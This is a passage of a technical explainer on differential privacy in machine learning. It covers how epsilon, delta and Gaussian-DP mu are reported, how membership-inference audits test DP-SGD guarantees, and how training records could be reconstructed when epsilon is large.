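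Some algorithms do leak this much. In a survey using a version of randomised response with an epsilon of 8, each respondent would give the true answer with probability 2,981/2,982 and the false one otherwise. Few people would feel protected by such a small chance of a false answer. Someone who knows only that an algorithm has an epsilon of 8 cannot rule out that it is as revealing as this survey.

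### Many limits at once

DP-SGD reveals much less than that survey because each run satisfies a range of (epsilon, delta) pairs. Every epsilon has a valid delta, which is larger when epsilon is smaller. Kifer and colleagues criticize many articles for considering only one of these pairs, which they say describes only a tiny part of the guarantee.

De and colleagues' most accurate CIFAR-10 model trained without extra data is a 40-layer network. They trained it for 2,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 9.4 and an expected batch size of 16,384 from 50,000 images, and reported an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 0.00001. The table lists that pair first, then other pairs of epsilon and delta that hold for the same run, calculated using a method explained below. The last column gives the highest detection rate that each pair allows at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

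| Epsilon | Delta | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00001 | 99.97% |
| 4 | 0.016 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 38% |
| 0 | 0.57 | 58% |

All these limits apply together, so the attacker can do no better than the lowest one. The pair with an epsilon of 2 limits detection to 24 percent. Nobody would publish that pair's delta of 0.17 as a headline guarantee, because on its own it would allow an algorithm to expose a record one time in six. But the published pair rules out such a failure, and the two pairs together guarantee much more than either does alone.

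Including every epsilon, not just these five, lowers the limit to 22 percent. Repeating the calculation at every false positive rate gives the trade-off curve, which is the lowest false negative rate that any attack can reach at each false positive rate. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proposed using this curve as the definition of privacy. They proved that the curve and the full collection of pairs contain the same information, so either can be converted into the other, as *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) also notes.

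### Gaussian DP

A full curve is awkward to report, but for many algorithms a single number, μ (mu), can describe it well. μ is defined by a guessing game that uses two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are a distance μ apart. Someone draws a value from one of the curves, and the attacker has to guess which curve it came from. An algorithm satisfies Gaussian DP with parameter μ if detecting any one record is at least as hard as this game at every false positive rate. If μ is zero, the two curves are identical and the attacker can only guess at random. A larger μ makes the game easier.

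The best strategy is to pick a threshold *z* and guess "member" whenever the number is above it. If the curve for non-members is centred on 0, the false positive rate is the share of that curve above *z*. A rate of 1 percent requires a *z* of 2.33, and a rate of 0.1 percent requires 3.09. The curve for members is centred on μ, so the share of it above the same threshold is

$$\text{best detection rate} \;=\; \Phi(\mu - z),$$

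where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

The game suits DP-SGD because the noise in training is Gaussian. If one record can move a sum by at most *C*, adding noise with a standard deviation of σ*C* gives a μ of exactly 1/σ. Repeating this for *T* steps multiplies μ by the square root of *T*, and Poisson sampling multiplies it by roughly the sampling probability. For De and colleagues' run, that probability is about 0.328, so μ is roughly 0.328 × √2,000 / 9.4, or 1.56.

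This shortcut can make training look more private than it is. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) therefore computed the run's trade-off curve with a numerical accountant and found that the smallest μ valid at every false positive rate is 1.57. One table in the paper lists 1.3 for the same run, but the paper's text and the rough calculation above both support the higher figure.

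The next table compares the limits from the published pair with those from a μ of 1.57. The last column shows the probability of membership that an attacker who started at 1 percent would assign after their best attack returned "member".

| False positive rate | Highest detection rate, published pair | Highest detection rate, μ = 1.57 | Belief after a "member" result, μ = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
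| 10% | 99.97% | 61% | 6% |
| 1% | 99.97% | 22% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 6% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 30% | 1.6% | 62% |

The last column comes from multiplying the old odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a "member" result is about 64 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. This raises the odds from 1:99 to about 64:99, so the attacker now believes there is a 39 percent chance that the person is a member. That is a serious suspicion, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

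A stricter attack can produce a stronger belief, as the last row shows, but it succeeds less often. Gaussian noise puts no limit on how confident an attacker can become, but the chance of getting strong enough evidence shrinks rapidly as that confidence rises. In the guessing game with a μ of 1.57, the median draw for a member multiplies the odds by 3.4, which raises a belief of 1 percent to 3.3 percent and a belief of 50 percent to 77 percent. The 97 percent figure requires a draw that multiplies the odds by at least 2,981, which happens for a member in only about one in 120,000 training runs.

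The μ of 1.57 in De and colleagues' run is still not strong protection. Dong and colleagues call a μ of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 "basically non-private", because at 3 an attacker can keep both error rates down to 7 percent. At 1.57 the attacker can keep both at about 22 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. These figures are limits on the best possible attack against the most exposed possible record, so they don't predict how well a practical attack will do.

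### Comparing epsilons with different deltas

Since each run satisfies many pairs, its published epsilon depends on the delta that the developer chose. Gomez and colleagues give the following values of μ for algorithms that simply add Gaussian noise:

| Epsilon | μ if delta is 10<sup>−5</sup> | μ if delta is 10<sup>−6</sup> | μ if delta is 10<sup>−9</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
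| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.54 |

An algorithm with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10<sup>−5</sup> has a μ of 1.31. One with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10<sup>−9</sup> has a μ of 1.26, so it is slightly more private despite its larger epsilon. Kulynych opens *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* with this example to show what is wrong with the usual way of reporting privacy.

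The apparent contradiction disappears when we compare both algorithms at the same delta. At 10<sup>−5</sup> their epsilons are 6 and about 5.7, and at 10<sup>−9</sup> they are about 8.3 and 8. A smaller delta leaves less of the bell curve's tail uncovered, so epsilon has to be larger. For two algorithms of this kind, the one with the smaller μ has the smaller epsilon at every delta.

Mismatched deltas are common because developers usually set delta according to the size of the dataset. De and colleagues used 10<sup>−5</sup> for CIFAR-10 and 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for ImageNet, which has far more images. At an epsilon of 8, their ImageNet model therefore has a somewhat stronger guarantee than their CIFAR-10 model. VaultGemma's delta is smaller still, at about one in 9 billion, so its epsilon of 2 gives each protected sequence a stricter guarantee than an epsilon of 2 would with the larger delta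 typical of a small dataset.

The table also shows that halving epsilon does not quite halve the attacker's advantage in the Gaussian game. At a delta of 10<sup>−5</sup>, going from 8 to 4 reduces μ from 1.67 to 0.92. An epsilon of 8 is clearly worse than an epsilon of 1, but far less than a thousand times worse. Going from 8 to 1 reduces the factor in the definition from 2,981 to 2.7, but μ falls only about sixfold, to 0.27.

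### A lower epsilon for the same model

The published epsilon also depends on the accountant. Abadi and colleagues reported that changing the accountant lowered epsilon from 9.34 to 1.26. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) warns against assuming that less information leaks when epsilon falls for this reason.

In an extreme example from their own experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier on shopping records with a noise multiplier of 1.06. Adding up the epsilons of the individual steps gave a total of 8,421, while a Rényi accountant gave 10 for the same training. A basic membership attack detected 7.8 percent of members at a false positive rate of 5 percent, and the choice of accounting method could not affect that result.

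Erlingsson and colleagues were responding to a study by Jayaraman and Evans, who fixed epsilon and trained separate models using different accounting methods. Attacks worked better on the models with the more advanced accounting, which made the newer methods look less safe. Erlingsson and colleagues explain that a better accountant lets a developer reach the same epsilon with less noise. When they set epsilon to 10 using simple addition, the noise was so heavy that the classifier reached only 3 percent of the accuracy of a non-private one, and the attack did no better than guessing. With the Rényi accountant at the same epsilon, the classifier reached 71 percent of that accuracy, and the attack began to work.

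A developer who adopts a better accountant can therefore keep the noise as it was and publish a smaller epsilon, which changes nothing for the people in the data. Or they can keep the epsilon and reduce the noise, which makes the model more accurate but also more revealing. The published epsilon alone doesn't show which they did.

De and colleagues' figure of 8 is slightly too high for the same reason. A μ of 1.57 implies an epsilon of about 7.5 at their delta, so with a more precise accountant they could have reported that lower number for the same trained model.

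*Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) computes lower and upper limits on DP-SGD's true privacy curve, so a user can see how much the upper limit could still improve under the assumptions of the analysis. Researchers are still finding ways to prove lower epsilons. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026) presents a new Rényi accountant that gave lower epsilons than earlier Rényi accountants in every comparison. As the number of steps grew, it also gave lower epsilons than accountants that researchers describe as lossless. Those accountants analyse a simplified pair of probability distributions that stands in for the worst case, and this can overstate the privacy loss of long runs.

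### Where Gaussian DP fits badly

A single μ describes some algorithms much better than others. Gomez and colleagues measure the fit by regret, the most that a summary can understate an attacker's probability of error. For De and colleagues' run, the regret is about 0.1 percentage points with a μ of 1.57 and about 21 points with the published (ε, δ) pair. If the regret is below 1 point, the summary overstates the attacker's maximum advantage (the detection rate minus the false positive rate) by at most 2 points.

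They found that the regret stays below 1 point for DP-SGD if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. This assumes exact Poisson sampling and the add-or-remove definition of neighbouring datasets. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is well below 2. Its 100,000 steps should help, because the fit improves as training gets longer, but someone would have to compute its trade-off curve before reading its μ off the table above.

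A μ describes randomised response badly whatever the settings, because the evidence from a randomised answer has an upper limit and Gaussian evidence does not. In the coin-flipping survey, with an epsilon of about 1.1, no answer can be more than three times as likely from one kind of respondent as from the other. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, an attacker can detect at most 0.3 percent of the people whose true answer is yes. The smallest valid μ for this survey is 1.35, which would allow the attacker to detect about 4 percent at the same false positive rate. The μ is correct as an upper limit, but at a false positive rate this low it overstates the danger more than tenfold.

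The same formula gives a μ of 6.8 for the survey that records a false answer once in 2,982 times. Dong and colleagues say that a μ of 6 or more guarantees almost no privacy. An attacker can learn nearly every respondent's answer from the survey, while even the best attack on De and colleagues' model must make many mistakes. Yet both have an epsilon of 8, and the survey's delta of zero makes its guarantee look stronger.

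For some algorithms, no finite μ is valid. An algorithm known only to satisfy one pair with a delta above zero might publish a record outright with probability delta. An attacker who guessed "member" only after seeing the record published would detect some members without ever accusing a non-member, which is impossible in the game with two bell curves. Mathematicians also have no general trade-off curve for "report noisy max", which adds noise to several scores and releases only the name of the highest. PATE, a private training method in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels, relies on this technique, so a developer who uses PATE can't assume that an epsilon of 8 is as protective as it was for De and colleagues' model.

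## How close do membership attacks come to the guarantee?

How close an attack comes to the guarantee depends mostly on what the attacker can see and control. An attacker who inserts chosen gradients and watches every training step gets close to the proved limit. At a proved epsilon of 8, the strongest audits show that the true value is at least about 7. An attacker who can only plant an image and inspect the finished model usually falls well short of the limit. In a 2023 test at the same proved epsilon, this weaker attack showed only that the true value was at least 1.6. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from real protection and how much from weakness in the attacks.

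### How an audit works

A privacy accountant gives an upper limit on an algorithm's true epsilon, and a privacy audit gives a lower limit. The auditor acts as the attacker. Since epsilon limits how well any attack can do, an attack that does well proves that epsilon cannot be small.

The auditor chooses a canary, a record to plant in the training data. Common choices are a blank image and a photograph with the wrong label, because a model is unlikely to predict the label of such an image unless it trained on that image. The auditor then trains many models with the canary and many without it, using fresh random noise each time, and measures each model's error on the canary. Models that trained on the canary tend to have a lower error, so the auditor sets a threshold and guesses "member" whenever the error falls below it.

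Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models each way. The attack guesses "member" for 300 of the models that trained on the canary and for 10 of those that did not, so the detection rate is 30 percent and the false positive rate is 1 percent. Rearranging the definition of DP gives

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\text{detection rate} - \delta}{\text{false positive rate}} .$$

If these rates were exact, epsilon would have to be at least 3.4. But the attack may have done well by chance, so the auditor calculates a confidence interval for each rate and uses the end less favourable to the attack. With 95 percent confidence, the detection rate is at least 27.2 percent and the false positive rate is at most 1.8 percent, which reduces the lower limit on epsilon to 2.7.

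Confirming a large epsilon in this way takes many models. Even if the attack never made a mistake, 1,000 models trained with the target example and 1,000 trained without it could establish only that epsilon is at least 5.6, because zero false positives in 1,000 models is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of 0.37 percent. Establishing that epsilon is at least 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind.

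Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use the shape of the trade-off curve to infer a higher epsilon from the same models. The formula above has to hold for every algorithm, including one as revealing as the survey that records a false answer once in 2,982 times. An auditor who knows that the algorithm adds Gaussian noise can instead calculate how large μ must be for an attack to reach the measured error rates. In the example, a false positive rate of 1.8 percent corresponds to a threshold of 2.09, and a detection rate of 27.2 percent then requires a μ of 1.48. At a delta of 10<sup>−5</sup>, this μ corresponds to an epsilon of about 6.9, compared with 2.7 from the general formula.

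In a test with a worst-case dataset, the Gaussian method came close to the true epsilon with 1,000 observations, while the general formula needed 100 million. The Gaussian method's estimate is valid only if the trade-off curve is Gaussian.

### Auditing with one training run

Few developers can afford to train a large model twice, let alone thousands of times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use many canaries in one run instead of many runs. They flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train the model, and score each canary, such as by how much the model's error on it fell during training. They then guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and can abstain on the rest.

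If delta is zero, each guess is correct with a probability of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + *e*<sup>ε</sup>), or 98.2 percent at an epsilon of 4. If the auditor guesses correctly more often than luck could explain under a given epsilon, the true epsilon must be larger.

All the guesses depend on the same model, so they are not independent. The group rule accounts for this, but it multiplies epsilon by the number of canaries, which makes the result useless. But Steinke and colleagues proved that, when delta is negligible, the auditor does no better than if each coin flip had gone through its own round of randomised response. One run with 1,000 canaries is then nearly as informative as 1,000 runs with one canary each.

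The method is less precise when delta is above zero, because the proof must then allow for an algorithm that very occasionally exposes many canaries at once. Training with Gaussian noise shouldn't behave like that, but the method assumes nothing about the algorithm, so it can't rule it out. In Steinke and colleagues' example, which uses simple Gaussian noise, 100,000 canaries and a true epsilon of 4.38, the best lower limit they could reach was 2.7, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

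In 2024 Mahloujifar and colleagues introduced a variant that works directly with trade-off curves. As *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes it, the auditor groups the canaries into sets, trains on one canary from each set, and then guesses which one was used.

### Attackers who see every step

In 2021 Nasr and a different group of colleagues let an attacker see every noisy gradient and choose the canary's gradient, as the standard proof allows. The attack nearly reached the proved limit, but only when they also controlled the whole training set and left it empty apart from the canary. With ordinary CIFAR-10 images and a proved epsilon of 8, the attack's lower limit on epsilon was below 1. This left open the possibility that real datasets leak much less than the worst case.

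The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues largely removed that hope for this kind of attacker. Their canary is a gradient with a single nonzero entry, which has the full length *C*. At each step, the auditor measures how far the noisy sum points in the canary's direction, once with the canary added and once without. A run of 2,500 steps therefore provides thousands of observations, so two runs are enough for the audit. The auditor calculates a lower limit for a single step, then uses an accountant to extend it to the whole run.

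At a proved epsilon of 8, these audits gave lower limits on epsilon between 5.8 and 7.1, depending on the dataset, the network and the statistical method. The limits were about as high for CIFAR-10 photographs and shopping records as for a dataset of random pixels with random labels, so the data make little difference when the attacker can insert gradients. Even with a better accounting method, nobody can prove a much lower epsilon for these runs without assuming a weaker attacker.

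Attackers who see every step can also do well with planted images. Planted images gave nearly tight limits for epsilons below 10 on a wide residual network, the type De and colleagues used, but much lower limits on a simpler convolutional network. The audit worked best with only the first 250 of the 2,500 steps, since later steps revealed less about the planted image.

Audits that use a single training run give smaller lower bounds on epsilon for the same kind of attacker. Steinke and colleagues inserted 5,000 canary gradients into a CIFAR-10 run, which reduced accuracy from 78 to 76 percent at an epsilon of 8. For proved epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5.

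Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (*Let's Ask Gauss*, 2026) found that much of this shortfall comes from turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, which throws information away. They keep the scores as numbers. Each score adds up a canary's observations over thousands of steps, so the scores closely follow a bell curve. The auditor estimates the centre and width of one curve for the included canaries and another for the excluded ones, then takes the pair with the smallest epsilon among all pairs that fit the data at 95 percent confidence.

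A June 2026 comparison of the three methods on CIFAR-10 used 5,000 canaries and a claimed epsilon of 8. Three errors were then deliberately introduced that made the true epsilon larger than claimed.

| Training run | True epsilon | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise scaled to half the clipping norm | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
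| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Sampling rate twice the stated one | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit reveals an error only if its lower limit on epsilon exceeds the claimed 8. Agrawal and colleagues' method detected all three errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues' detected two, and Steinke and colleagues' detected none. A developer who had added half the required noise and used the weakest audit would have got a lower limit of 5.5, and might have concluded that the code was correct. Better audits have found errors in published code, but passing a weak one is little evidence that a claim is true.

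The strongest of these methods depends on the bell-curve assumption, while the other two work for any algorithm. Agrawal and colleagues checked the assumption against the scores from their training runs and found a close fit. All the figures in the table also require inserting gradients and recording every step, which a developer can do to test their own code but an outsider usually can't.

### When the attacker sees only the final model

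Someone who downloads a model sees its final parameters but nothing from the earlier training steps. Nasr and colleagues also audited this situation, training 1,000 models with a planted image and 1,000 without, all at an epsilon of 8. The highest lower limit on epsilon was about 1.6, for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The limits were much lower for a simpler network and for shopping records, and the dataset of random pixels gave no useful limit. A model that has learned little from its data can reveal little about it, and the wide network had learned the most, with a test accuracy above 70 percent, compared with below 50 percent for the simpler network and for the shopping records.

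The same kind of attack was very effective on models trained with clipping but no noise. It gave lower limits of 23 to 41, depending on the clipping norm, and the experiment had too few models to support a figure above 44. The attack could therefore detect a planted image, and the noise at an epsilon of 8 blocked most of what it could otherwise detect. This is some of the best evidence that an epsilon of 8 provides useful protection in practice, even though the definition alone guarantees so little.

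Stronger attacks have since narrowed the gap. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) assumes an attacker who chooses a sequence of gradients before training begins and then sees only the finished model. The most effective sequence puts the largest gradient that clipping allows on a single parameter. When this gradient was inserted at every step, the audit matched the accountant's upper limit, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra protection.

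If the canary pushes one parameter the same way at every step, that parameter's final value includes the sum of those pushes and the noise from each step. This total is as useful for detecting the canary as the full list of steps would be.

The audits fell short of the upper limit when the canary entered only some of the batches, as it normally would. Cebere and colleagues then tried a more powerful attacker who also designs the error function that the model minimises. This attacker reached the limit when batches were large relative to the noise, but not when they were small. The researchers take the remaining gap as strong evidence that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy when batches are small, though by less than theorists have proved for convex functions.

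These attackers choose gradients, and nobody has shown how to build a real record that would produce the worst sequence of gradients. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), Annamalai and De Cristofaro avoided this objection by planting an image that stood out from the rest of the data and looking only at the final model. But they also chose the model's initial parameters to make the image easier to detect. The guarantee still covers this attack because it holds for any initial parameters. At a proved epsilon of 10, they obtained lower limits on epsilon of about 6.5 on handwritten digits and 5.0 on CIFAR-10.

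A developer who starts from their own random parameters is not exposed to this particular attack, but one who fine-tunes a model downloaded from a stranger might be. The result also shows how quickly a low audit figure can go out of date, since Nasr and colleagues had found a large gap for final-model attacks only a year earlier.

### How much the statistics matter

Many of these lower limits hold with less than the stated 95 percent confidence. Modi and colleagues identify two common shortcuts. Auditors often choose the best threshold and measure the error rates on the same models, which favours thresholds that did well by luck. They also assume a Gaussian trade-off curve when the true curve is not exactly Gaussian. Random sampling and hiding the intermediate models can both change the curve's shape.

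These shortcuts can greatly raise the lower limit on epsilon. Modi and colleagues trained 1,000 models on handwritten digits at a proved epsilon of 10, half of them with a blank image as the canary. The lower limit was 4.0 with both shortcuts, 2.3 when they reserved half the models for choosing the threshold, and 0.9 when they also dropped the Gaussian assumption. The limits differed because the standard of proof changed, while the models leaked the same amount in each case.

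Several audits that nearly reached the proved limit, including those by Nasr, Cebere and Annamalai and their respective colleagues, used these shortcuts. The concern is weakest for attackers who insert a gradient and see each step, because the curve for one step of Gaussian noise without random sampling is exactly Gaussian, but auditors of final models cannot assume a Gaussian curve.

### Ordinary records and less informed attackers

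Auditors choose canaries that are easy to detect, unlike most people's records. Modi and colleagues compared canaries from common and uncommon groups in a set of coloured digits, where three-quarters of each class had one colour and a quarter had the other. A canary with the uncommon colour gave a lower limit of 1.1, compared with 0.04 for one with the common colour. Both limits fell to zero when the researchers chose the threshold on separate models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the general pattern that unusual records are more exposed.

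Attackers also know less than the guarantee assumes. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024), Lowy, Li and colleagues proposed a measure called practical membership privacy, which assumes the attacker is unsure what the rest of the dataset contains. They calculated it for two basic DP algorithms, one of which adds Gaussian noise, and found that a large epsilon often corresponds to a much smaller value on the new measure.

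The toy batch of three records shows why this can happen. The attacker knew the gradients of records 2 and 3, so they could subtract them and examine what remained. An attacker who doesn't know those records can't subtract their gradients, which then act as additional noise and make record 1 harder to detect.

This explains typical records well, but it probably doesn't extend to the most unusual ones. Other records can hide a record's gradient only if they push the model in similar directions, so a record that pushes in a different direction is protected almost entirely by the added noise. Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores of absent canaries with the scores that noise alone would produce, and found no detectable contribution from the real training data.

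The explanation also holds only while the attacker knows little about the rest of the data. DP is useful largely because it does not need that assumption, and a developer who relies on the assumption has to consider who might have that data. For example, a hospital's former employee may know far more about its patients than a stranger does.

### Comparing DP-SGD with other defences

Instead of DP, some developers use heuristic defences, which come with no proof but are supposed to stop realistic attacks with less loss of accuracy. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared five of them with DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, with an epsilon so large that the formal guarantee was meaningless. None of the five was competitive with DP-SGD.

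Earlier evaluations had made the heuristic defences look much better, partly because they used weak attacks and partly because they did not measure the leakage of the most exposed records. An attack that identifies one person in a hundred with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else is right 50.5 percent of the time. That is close to chance, even though privacy has failed completely for that one person. When Aerni and colleagues focused on the most exposed records, they found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage about tenfold.

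One of the five defences, HAMP, trains a model to be less confident and then disguises the confidence scores that users see. The attack ignores those scores. It shows the model 18 shifted or mirrored versions of an image and records which ones the model gives the image's training label. Modi and colleagues reproduced this attack with mislabelled canaries and detected 28.5 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. By comparison, no attack on De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, which has an epsilon of 8, can detect more than about 6 percent at that rate.

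HAMP failed because it hid evidence of membership from the model's answers but left the memorised labels in the model. DP-SGD limits what the model learns from each record, so an attacker gains much less by querying the model differently, even when epsilon is too large for the formal guarantee to mean much. The comparison strongly favours large-epsilon DP-SGD over heuristic defences, but it doesn't show how large an epsilon is safe.

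### Membership attacks on language models

The strongest membership attacks involve training many reference models, some with the target record and some without, to learn how a model behaves in each case. This takes a great deal of compute for language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran such attacks on an unusually large scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), using models with up to 1 billion parameters. The attacks did better than guessing, but in practical settings their AUC was below 70 (guessing scores 50).

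Those models were trained without DP. If an attack barely works on an unprotected language model, its failure on one trained with DP is poor evidence that the DP training helped, so an auditor first needs an attack that succeeds without DP.

Panda, Tang and colleagues designed canaries that are easier to detect in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025). On a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters and no DP, these canaries raised the detection rate from 4.2 to 49.6 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Their audit of a model with a proved epsilon of 4 gave a lower limit on epsilon of about 1. The auditor could not insert gradients, see intermediate models or train reference models, so the result is closer to what an outsider could achieve. For simple Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 4 and a delta of 10<sup>−5</sup>, no attack can detect more than about 8 percent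 of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Outsiders also can't plant canaries in a model that is already on the market. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a way to audit such a model using records known to have been in its training data and others known to have been left out. The two sets may differ in ways unrelated to membership. If the excluded documents are all newer, for example, an attack can appear to detect membership when it has only detected the date. The method therefore corrects its estimate for such differences. A one-run audit avoids this problem by choosing the members with coin flips, but only the developer can do that.

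### A filter that defeats the audits

Planted images are so hard to detect in a finished model that the true epsilon may be far below the proved one. Modi and colleagues tested this possibility in August 2026 by changing DP-SGD so that audits would find even less. After each pass through the data, their filter drops the five images in each class whose gradients have the largest entries. Over 100 passes, it removed about 8 percent of a handwritten-digit dataset and 10 percent of CIFAR-10.

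The filter does not change the proved epsilon. An image's score depends only on that image and on the current model, which is already private. Suppose two datasets differ by one canary, and the filter removes the five highest-scoring images from each. If the canary is among the five, the filter removes another image in its place from the dataset without the canary. The filtered datasets still differ by only one record, so the usual accounting applies.

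At a proved epsilon of 10, the filter greatly affected the audits. The filter lowered test accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in these experiments.

| Planted image | Dataset | Lower limit without filter | Lower limit with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Altered to fool the model | Digits | 3.03 | 0 |
| Wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Wrong label | Digits | 2.45 | 0.69 |
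| Built along the direction in which the data vary least | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Built along the direction in which the data vary least | Digits | 3.46 | 0 |

Modi and colleagues suggest that either the filtered algorithm leaks less than the proof allows or the audits miss some of the leakage. A lower limit of zero is compatible with both explanations, since it means only that the attack detected no leakage.

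Some of their evidence suggests the improvement is real. The filter removes most canaries early, so the model has little chance to memorise them. The researchers tried to design an image that would escape the filter, but they could only delay its removal from about the 6th pass to the 17th, and the resulting image was easier to hide than the one they started with. They also checked whether removing the most exposed images made others more exposed. The most detectable of the remaining images still gave a much weaker result than a canary had without the filter.

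Attackers who could insert gradients did much better. In one attack, the researchers added 500 canary gradients pointing one way and 600 slightly smaller ones pointing the other way, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the larger gradients, which left the smaller ones uncancelled. The lower limit on epsilon for the whole group rose from 4.4 to 27.3. This shows that the filter can increase leakage and that audits with a single planted image would not reveal it. The result does not contradict the proved limit of 10, because a group's epsilon can be far larger than one record's.

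The researchers could not reproduce this attack with real images because they could not control the size of the gradients closely enough. For someone who sees only the final model and can plant only images, the optimistic view remains possible but unproved. A developer who used the filter could not use these audits to justify publishing an epsilon near zero, and the proved value would still be 10.

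The filter also protects some people by excluding them from training. When 99.5 percent of the coloured digits in each class had one colour, the filter removed every digit with the other colour. The finished model could reveal little about those digits, but it also had almost no chance to learn from them.

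## Can training records be reconstructed when epsilon is large?

At an epsilon of 8, an attacker usually can't reconstruct a record with a lot of unpredictable information, such as a photograph or a long random number. In some experiments, attackers failed to recover such records even at an epsilon of a billion, although no guarantee rules out reconstruction at that level. Short secrets are much easier to recover. A yes-or-no diagnosis can be as easy to infer as whether the person's record was in the training data, and a secret quickly loses protection when it appears there several times.

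### Why more candidates make an attack harder

A membership attack chooses between two answers, while a reconstruction attack chooses among everything the record might have contained. Cyffers illustrates the difference with randomised response. If a question has *K* possible answers, the survey returns the true one with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{K-1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise picks one of the false answers at random. The coin-flipping survey, with two answers and an epsilon of ln 3, returns the truth 75 percent of the time. If respondents instead choose one of 3,790 emoji, the same epsilon returns a wrong emoji 99.92 percent of the time. Returning the true emoji 75 percent of the time takes an epsilon of about 9.3.

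The emoji survey needs a larger epsilon because epsilon measures how much more likely the true answer is than each individual false answer. At an epsilon of 9.3, the survey is about 11,000 times as likely to return the true emoji as any particular wrong one, but there are 3,789 wrong ones. At an epsilon of 8, it would return the true answer 44 percent of the time, compared with 99.97 percent for a yes-or-no survey.

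An attacker with a good membership test could try to reconstruct training records by running the test on every candidate record. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, prove that this can work if the attacker can list the candidates and the test almost never gives a false positive. Their proof assumes the attacker can design the distribution that the training data come from.

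When there are many candidates, a test needs an extremely low false positive rate. A nine-digit secret has a billion candidates, so a test with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would flag about a million wrong numbers. If the model has a guarantee as strong as De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model (μ = 1.57), a test strict enough to flag only one wrong number on average would flag the right one at most about five times in a million.

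### Limits based on the attacker's best guess

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, turned this reasoning into a formal limit. Their attacker knows the training algorithm, the finished model and every record except one. The attacker also has a prior, which gives a probability for each thing the missing record could be. An analyst decides how close a reconstruction must come to count as a success, then calculates κ (kappa), the chance that the attacker's best guess would succeed without the model. If delta is zero,

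$$\text{chance of success with the model} \;\le\; \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

At an epsilon of 8, someone trying to recover a random four-digit number can succeed at most 30 percent of the time. For a nine-digit number, the limit is about three in a million.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) derives a tighter limit on reconstruction directly from the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps, and tests it with an attack. The attacker has a list of candidate images and sees the noisy gradient from every step. At each step, the attacker subtracts the gradients of the known records and measures how closely each candidate's gradient aligns with what remains. The attacker then picks the candidate with the highest total across all steps.

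With ten candidates, the attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers came close to the limit at epsilons of 1, 10 and 100. Balle and colleagues' earlier limit was 100 percent at epsilons of 10 and 100, so it gave no information at those values.

The experiments also showed that epsilon alone does not determine the risk. Hayes and colleagues compared runs of 100 steps on handwritten digits, all with an epsilon of 4 and a delta of 0.00001. When each batch included almost the whole dataset, the upper limit on the attack's success rate was about 35 percent, and the attack reached 32 percent. When each record had a 1 percent chance of entering a batch, the limit was 20 percent and the attack reached 15 percent. Guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time in both cases.

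### One curve for three risks

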